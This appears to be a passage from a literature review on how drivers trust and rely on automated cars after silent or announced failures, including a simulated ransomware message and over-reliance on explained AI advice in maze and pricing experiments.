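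This recovery is reasonable if the fault has gone away, but may be over-reliance if it has not. After the second swerve, the early group's car drove normally for about 23 km. A faulty car that swerved at random every 5 km on average would have only about a 1% chance of driving that far without swerving again, but one that swerved every 50 km on average would have about a 63% chance. Driving 23 km without a swerve is therefore strong evidence against a frequent fault but weak evidence against a rare one.

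Knowing what caused the swerves would help a driver judge whether to expect another. Ebinger and colleagues suggest that trust recovers as drivers fit the failure into their understanding of the system, but they did not measure that understanding or ask drivers what had caused the swerves. No group received an explanation afterwards, so it is unknown whether one would have changed the recovery.

Drivers relied on the car less in the riskier second drive than in the calm first one. In the second drive, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on their performance. They took over 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the tablet, down from 42%. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8. Any of the three changes could have caused these differences.

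### A missing turn signal and a ransom demand

Drivers can respond to a failure only if something alerts them to it. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, compared an announced failure with a silent one. Thirty-seven people completed three drives in a simulated Level 3 car while doing a word-search puzzle. One drive had no failure. In the drive with the silent failure, the turn signals did not appear on the displays as the car overtook another vehicle. In the drive with the announced failure, a message on the central screen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their encrypted data.

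The car drove equally well every time and never signaled the driver to take over. Recordings failed for a few people, leaving usable recordings from 32 drivers for the silent failure and 33 for the ransom demand.

| | Missing turn signals | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|
| Took over | 6 of 32 | 9 of 33 |
| Left the automation on | 26 of 32 | 24 of 33 |

The difference in takeovers was not significant, but fewer people went back to the puzzle after the ransom demand (24) than after the silent failure (32; p = .017). Someone who leaves the automation on but stops doing a puzzle is still relying on the car, though less completely, and counting takeovers alone would miss that change.

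The six takeovers after the missing turn signals are weak evidence that drivers detected the failure, because only one of the six drivers reported noticing it. The others may have taken over because overtaking in traffic made them nervous. *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), a paper on where the same drivers looked, reports that most of them did not notice the faulty signal.

Every driver could see the ransom demand, but it also created a danger. Nearly half of the drivers looked at it for more than 12 seconds. One took over and crashed about four seconds after the demand appeared, although the automation had been driving normally.

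Even so, it would be unfair to call every takeover after the ransom demand a mistake. The attack affected only the screen, but the drivers did not know that, and the car did nothing to help them find out. If hackers had also reached the steering, leaving the automation on could have been much more dangerous than taking over.

Some drivers recognised this problem. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022), one asks, "Is it the tablet or the automated driving system that is hacked?" Others described the message as spam or a display glitch. These drivers saw evidence of an attack, unlike the people in the barrel survey who had not read about hacking, but some still did not know what it meant for the car.

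Reports of this experiment conflict on trust. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, an earlier report, describes trust as falling after both failures, especially after the ransom demand. The 2023 journal paper found no significant difference between the three drives on its main scale of trust in the situation, but it did find lower trust among drivers who took over than among those who did not. Distrust may have led them to take over, but the drivers answered after each drive, so a stressful takeover could also have lowered their trust.

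### Displays that might reveal a silent failure

A car cannot warn its driver about a hazard it has failed to detect, but it can continuously show what it has detected and where it plans to go. Wang and colleagues tested whether this display helps drivers catch the mistake in time. Their 48 drivers were in four groups of 12. One group saw boxes around detected objects, one saw the planned path, one saw both and one saw only the road. Half of each group drove at night. The boxes had labels and colours, such as blue for pedestrians, and the path was a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping.

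In three of the six failures, the hazard was visible from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle in front of a pedestrian. A takeover meant turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of its travel. After a takeover, the simulator paused and the driver rated their awareness, trust and sense of safety.

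The takeover results cover 218 of a possible 288 events. Drivers took over in 186 of these, or about 85%, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether they took over. However, the researchers calculated that with 12 people per display, the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Driving conditions mattered more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. They were also less likely to take over at night or when the hazard was hidden.

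The displays had clearer effects on the ratings. Compared with no display, boxes alone raised awareness by about 0.6 points on a scale up to 7. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91, and the planned path raised them by about 16 points alone and about 21 with the boxes.

The increase in trust deserves some suspicion because the path display increased drivers' trust even though the system failed in all six test events, and in each failure the green line could point straight at the hazard. Drivers may have trusted the car more because it showed them what it was about to do, which would be sensible if they used the line to catch its mistakes. The experiment found no sign that the extra trust made them less likely to take over, but a study of this size could have missed such an effect.

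Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly. In their statistical model, each display made drivers more aware, and more aware drivers were more likely to take over. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would naturally feel more aware than someone who had just hit one, so a successful takeover may have raised their rating. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings.

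The paper also contradicts itself about awareness at night. The results section reports it as 0.25 points lower, but the discussion describes it as higher and attributes this to extra vigilance. Lower awareness fits better with the finding that drivers took over later and less often in the dark.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

After a silent failure, a driver has to notice that something went wrong before they can look for a cause. Someone who never notices the missing turn signals has no reason to wonder whether the screen or the software is broken. A message afterwards could tell them the signals had failed, but the car can send one only if it detected the failure.

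A driver can take over without diagnosing the fault. A driver who sees the green line running through a pedestrian has about a second to spare and needs to brake, whichever component is responsible.

A display can therefore help people notice a failure without helping them find its cause. The table compares two faults that would both send the car towards a pedestrian. The comparison follows from the design of the displays, and the researchers did not test it.

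| Display | Perception misses the pedestrian | The planner ignores a detected pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car keeps going | The car keeps going |
| Planned path | The line runs through the pedestrian | The line runs through the pedestrian |
| Boxes | The pedestrian has no box | The pedestrian has a box, but the car keeps going |
| Both | No box, and the line runs through the pedestrian | A box, and the line runs through the pedestrian |

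The planned path gives an early warning of either fault but looks the same for both. Boxes can show afterwards which fault occurred, but they give no early warning of the planner's mistake. A neat blue box around the pedestrian could even reassure the driver until the car fails to slow down.

Only the combined display warns of both faults and distinguishes them. Yet drivers who used it rated their awareness about 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only boxes, and the researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded those using the combined display. If so, the display that gives the most evidence for diagnosing a fault may be harder to use while driving. A car could avoid this problem by showing one kind of information on the road and replaying the event with both kinds after it has stopped.

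Wang and colleagues' experiment could easily have tested whether drivers could diagnose the fault. The simulator paused after each takeover, and the researchers knew which failure they had planted, so they could have asked drivers, before any other question, which part of the system had failed. The experiment would also have needed planner faults. Its failures represented hazards that the system had missed, so a driver could have scored well by answering "perception" every time.

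### Diagnosis and reliance in the same people

None of these studies measured how accurately people identified the fault, so none could compare accuracy with reliance in the same people. The ransomware experiment came closest. The researchers knew that only the screen was affected, recorded who took over, and asked the same drivers whether they had noticed anything abnormal. But they sorted the answers into themes such as "spam" and "display failure" without marking them right or wrong or matching them to each driver's behaviour. Doing both might show whether the drivers who took over were those who thought the hackers had reached the driving system.

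*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines measures of what drivers did with their own ratings of how well they understood the car's behaviour. Its 24 drivers had to steer away from a motorcycle in each of eight automated trials and gave the ratings afterwards. None of the rating questions asked what caused the failure. The instructions could have misled drivers about the cause, because they warned that the system "may falsely detect objects", whereas the planned fault was a failure to detect the motorcyclist. A driver who remembered the briefing could have felt well informed and still named the wrong fault.

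Measuring diagnosis and reliance in separate groups would not show whether the drivers who identify a fault are the ones who take over when they should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of drivers correctly identify the fault and half take over when they should. Both averages would be 50% whether these were the same drivers or different ones. If they are the same, a correct diagnosis may be helping them decide when to intervene. If they are different, everyone who identifies the fault lets the car make the mistake, and everyone who intervenes has misidentified the fault.

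## Over-reliance on explained advice outside driving

Few driving studies included advice that people should reject, but researchers in other fields have often given people wrong answers from an AI, with and without explanations, and recorded how many they accepted. Although none of these experiments asked people to diagnose a fault, they suggest when people will check a stated cause rather than simply believe it.

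### Mazes with a wrong exit

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to choose which of a maze's four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. People in a pilot study had solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so participants had no strong reason to prefer the AI's judgement to their own. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would score 25%.

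The easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Participants practised with feedback, then solved 30 easy and medium mazes or 15 hard ones without it. The suggestion came in one of five formats:

- No explanation, only the suggested exit.
- A written path beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right".
- A highlighted path drawn on the maze.
- An incomplete path, which stopped wherever the AI had gone through a wall.
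- A two-colour path, which turned blue after going through a wall.

Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the AI's path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, since one interval extends to 154 and a difference in percentage points cannot exceed 100. Converting them to odds ratios shows how much higher the odds of accepting a wrong exit were than with a highlighted path.

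| Compared with a highlighted path | Maze | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |

The effect in the hard mazes is large. If people accepted 20% of wrong exits with highlights, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean they accepted about 59% without an explanation.

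Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes errors easy to see. The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it looks, because the intervals for easy and medium mazes are wide enough to include a large benefit, and the differences from the hard-maze result could be due to chance. People also accepted far fewer wrong exits in easy mazes, which left little for the highlights to prevent.

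The evidence about format is firmer. People who read the written path accepted wrong exits about as often as people who received no explanation. However, the researchers recruited the written-path group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to formats.

None of the 15 people who saw the two-colour path accepted a wrong exit, but with so small a sample, the true share who would accept at least one could still be as high as about 22%. The result still suggests that most participants who over-relied had missed the evidence rather than dismissed it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first "weak" automation bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence against the system, and the second "strong", in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway.

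People could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one, as in the CW-Net preprint. For example, a participant who saw the path cross a wall and then guessed another exit would not count as over-relying.

### Why people check or don't check

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that when people can accept a suggestion, check it or do the task alone, they tend to choose whichever seems most worthwhile for the effort. Without an explanation, checking the suggested exit means solving the maze. Highlights save a lot of that work in a hard maze and almost none in an easy one, while a long list of directions saves little in either.

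They think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking the ingredients took about as much effort as estimating the calories. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos similarly said that few existing explanation methods make checking much easier than doing the task, and suggested that researchers may need to build some that do.

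Two further experiments tested the account. In the first, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times higher at one cent than at 50 cents, and about 12 times higher without highlights than with them. Making errors easier to see therefore had a larger effect than multiplying the reward by 50.

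The other experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggested exit and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written paths. These sums are small, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. People also paid for highlights in medium mazes, where the researchers had found no clear reduction in over-reliance, so willingness to pay for an explanation does not show that it protects people from errors.

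The same reasoning can be extended to faults. Suppose a car states a cause that is right with probability $p$. Knowing the true cause is worth $v$ to the driver, and believing a false one costs $\ell$. Checking the stated cause takes effort $k$ and always shows whether it is right. Diagnosing the fault unaided takes effort $d$ and always succeeds. On average, the driver's options are worth:

- Accept the stated cause: $pv-(1-p)\ell$
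- Diagnose unaided: $v-d$
- Check, and diagnose unaided only if the stated cause is wrong: $v-k-(1-p)d$

Checking is better than diagnosing unaided when

$$k<pd.$$

It therefore has to be cheaper than an unaided diagnosis, and the less reliable the explanations are, the cheaper it has to be. But this condition isn't enough, because the driver can also accept the stated cause with no effort at all. Checking is better than accepting when

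$$k<(1-p)(v+\ell-d).$$

With invented values of $v=10$, $\ell=5$, $d=5$ and $k=2$, the best choice depends on how reliable the explanations are:

| Explanations that are right | Accept | Diagnose unaided | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 5 | 6 |

When 90% of the explanations are right, the driver does best to accept them all, even though checking one takes less than half the effort of diagnosing the fault unaided. The driver will then believe a false cause one time in ten. More accurate explanations can therefore leave people less prepared for the remaining errors.

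### Explanations, trust and responsibility

To keep trust from influencing the results, the researchers in the maze experiments called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave the AI no name and did not tell participants how accurate it was. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an explanation changes how people see the AI.

Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with a recommendation from an AI. About half of them also saw an explanation based on SHAP values, the measure of each feature's contribution that Omeiza and colleagues used. The original AI was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its recommendations in the experiment were right, which is no better than guessing between the two answers at random.

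The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a right first judgement for a wrong recommendation (a "negative consultation") and how often they corrected a wrong first judgement by following a right recommendation (a "positive consultation"). Participants averaged 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations over the 12 cars. Negative consultations are only part of over-reliance, because a person who was already wrong can accept a wrong recommendation without changing their answer.

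After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to negative consultations.

| Link | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 | .006 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | < .001 |
| Perceived transparency → holding the AI responsible | 0.664 | < .001 |
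| Trust in the AI's competence → negative consultations | 0.265 | .019 |
| Holding the AI responsible → negative consultations | 0.327 | < .001 |
| Perceived transparency → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 | .045 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each indirect route gives 0.211 through trust and 0.217 through responsibility. Together they outweigh the direct reduction of 0.255, leaving a total effect of 0.173 (p = .015). The total effect on positive consultations was almost the same, at 0.174 (p = .037). So people who found the AI more transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

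In the formula above, trust raises the driver's estimate of $p$, and holding the car responsible may lower $\ell$, the loss they expect to suffer from a mistake. Either change makes checking seem less worthwhile, so an explanation can make checking easier and still leave people less inclined to do it.

However, the evidence that explanations caused this is weak. The study randomly assigned who received explanations, but not who found the AI transparent. The published correlation between receiving explanations and negative consultations is 0.105, which corresponds to about 1.1 negative consultations per person with explanations and 0.85 without. With 200 people, a difference of that size is not significant (p = .14). Participants also rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it as more competent in order to justify their choices.

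The direct reduction is also uncertain. It is estimated for people with equal trust in the AI and equal views of its responsibility, but transparency and trust were so closely correlated (r = 0.77) that their effects are hard to separate.

These findings don't contradict the maze results. A path through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, but a participant who learns that a car's mileage lowered the AI's estimate would still have to work out what the car was worth to know whether the estimate was right.

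### Telling people why a system might be wrong

Even an accurate explanation of a system's weaknesses can increase over-reliance. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when these were unwarranted.

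Explanations may make a system's errors seem like understandable exceptions. The drivers whom Kraus et al. told about possible malfunctions also kept their trust when one occurred. Such information helps only if drivers can use it to predict when the system will fail. For example, drivers who are told that the camera works poorly in low sun know when to watch for errors, while those told only that sensors sometimes make mistakes are mostly given an excuse for them.

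Later experiments tested other ways to make people check an AI's advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. In one, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI. Those who learned that the AI could be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. Stressing that participants were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking. This is a reason to doubt one safeguard that Matschak and colleagues propose, which is to remind users that the final decision is theirs.

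Another approach is to make unthinking acceptance harder. Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who were just given an explanation, but they also liked and trusted the system less. Romeo and Conti report that the groups did about equally well when the AI was right, but Vasconcelos and colleagues say that the extra steps also led people to follow fewer correct recommendations.

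Most of the other studies in the review offer little evidence that explanations protect against over-reliance. Vered and colleagues found that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust. Cecil and colleagues tested 1,403 people and found that complex explanations increased the mental effort of the task. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps marking suspicious areas on a scan improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

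Expertise reduces over-reliance on wrong advice but does not eliminate it. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of the most experienced group from 82% to 46% and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%.

In three studies in the review, people mostly accepted AI recommendations that agreed with what they already believed, and showed no general tendency to follow the AI. A driver who suspects that a traffic cone caused the failure might likewise readily accept a message identifying the cone as the cause, but question one identifying the planner.

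Romeo and Conti left conference papers out of their review, though computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations there. They also describe the results study by study without combining the effect sizes, so the review can't show how much explanations change over-reliance on average.

### Checking a stated cause after a failure

A driver can most easily check a cause that is visible from the car. If the display gives "pedestrian ahead" as the reason for a stop, glancing at the road is much less work than diagnosing the stop unaided.

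| Stated cause of a stop | What the driver would have to do to check it | Cheap just after the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in the road | Look ahead | Yes, unless the pedestrian has gone |
| A parked van that the planner misjudged | Compare the detected objects with the planned path | Only if the car can replay them |
| A badly aligned lidar | Have the sensor tested | No |

Comparing a check with unaided diagnosis is less useful when the fault is hidden. Most drivers could not diagnose a planner at all, so almost any check would be easier, but there may be no check they can carry out. If a check shows that the stated cause is wrong, they still can't find the right one. Checking may still be worthwhile because it keeps them from acting on a false belief. A driver who would leave the cause unknown after rejecting the stated one should check whenever $k<(1-p)\ell$.

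Even an easy check is less conclusive on the road than in a maze. An unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right, but when an explanation cites a pedestrian, seeing one doesn't prove that the car stopped for them. Finding no pedestrian is more informative, because it points to a fault in either the explanation or the driving software. Repeating the drive without the supposed cause would help, as when Kenny and colleagues removed the traffic cone, but a driver in traffic can't reverse and try again.

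Drivers also have little time to check anything just after a failure. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people with less time to decide were more influenced by the AI's suggestion, although they resisted it better in a spatial reasoning task. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and wanted evidence that the tool worked in general.

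Checking becomes easier once the car has stopped, but the benefit depends on what the person will do next. A Level 2 driver about to switch the system back on could lose a great deal by believing a false cause. A Level 4 passenger has more time to check but would benefit less from knowing the cause. For the driver, the closest equivalent of the two-colour maze path would be a replay that marks the object named in the explanation and the spot where the car responded to it. If the marked spot is empty road, the driver can see the error without understanding the planner.
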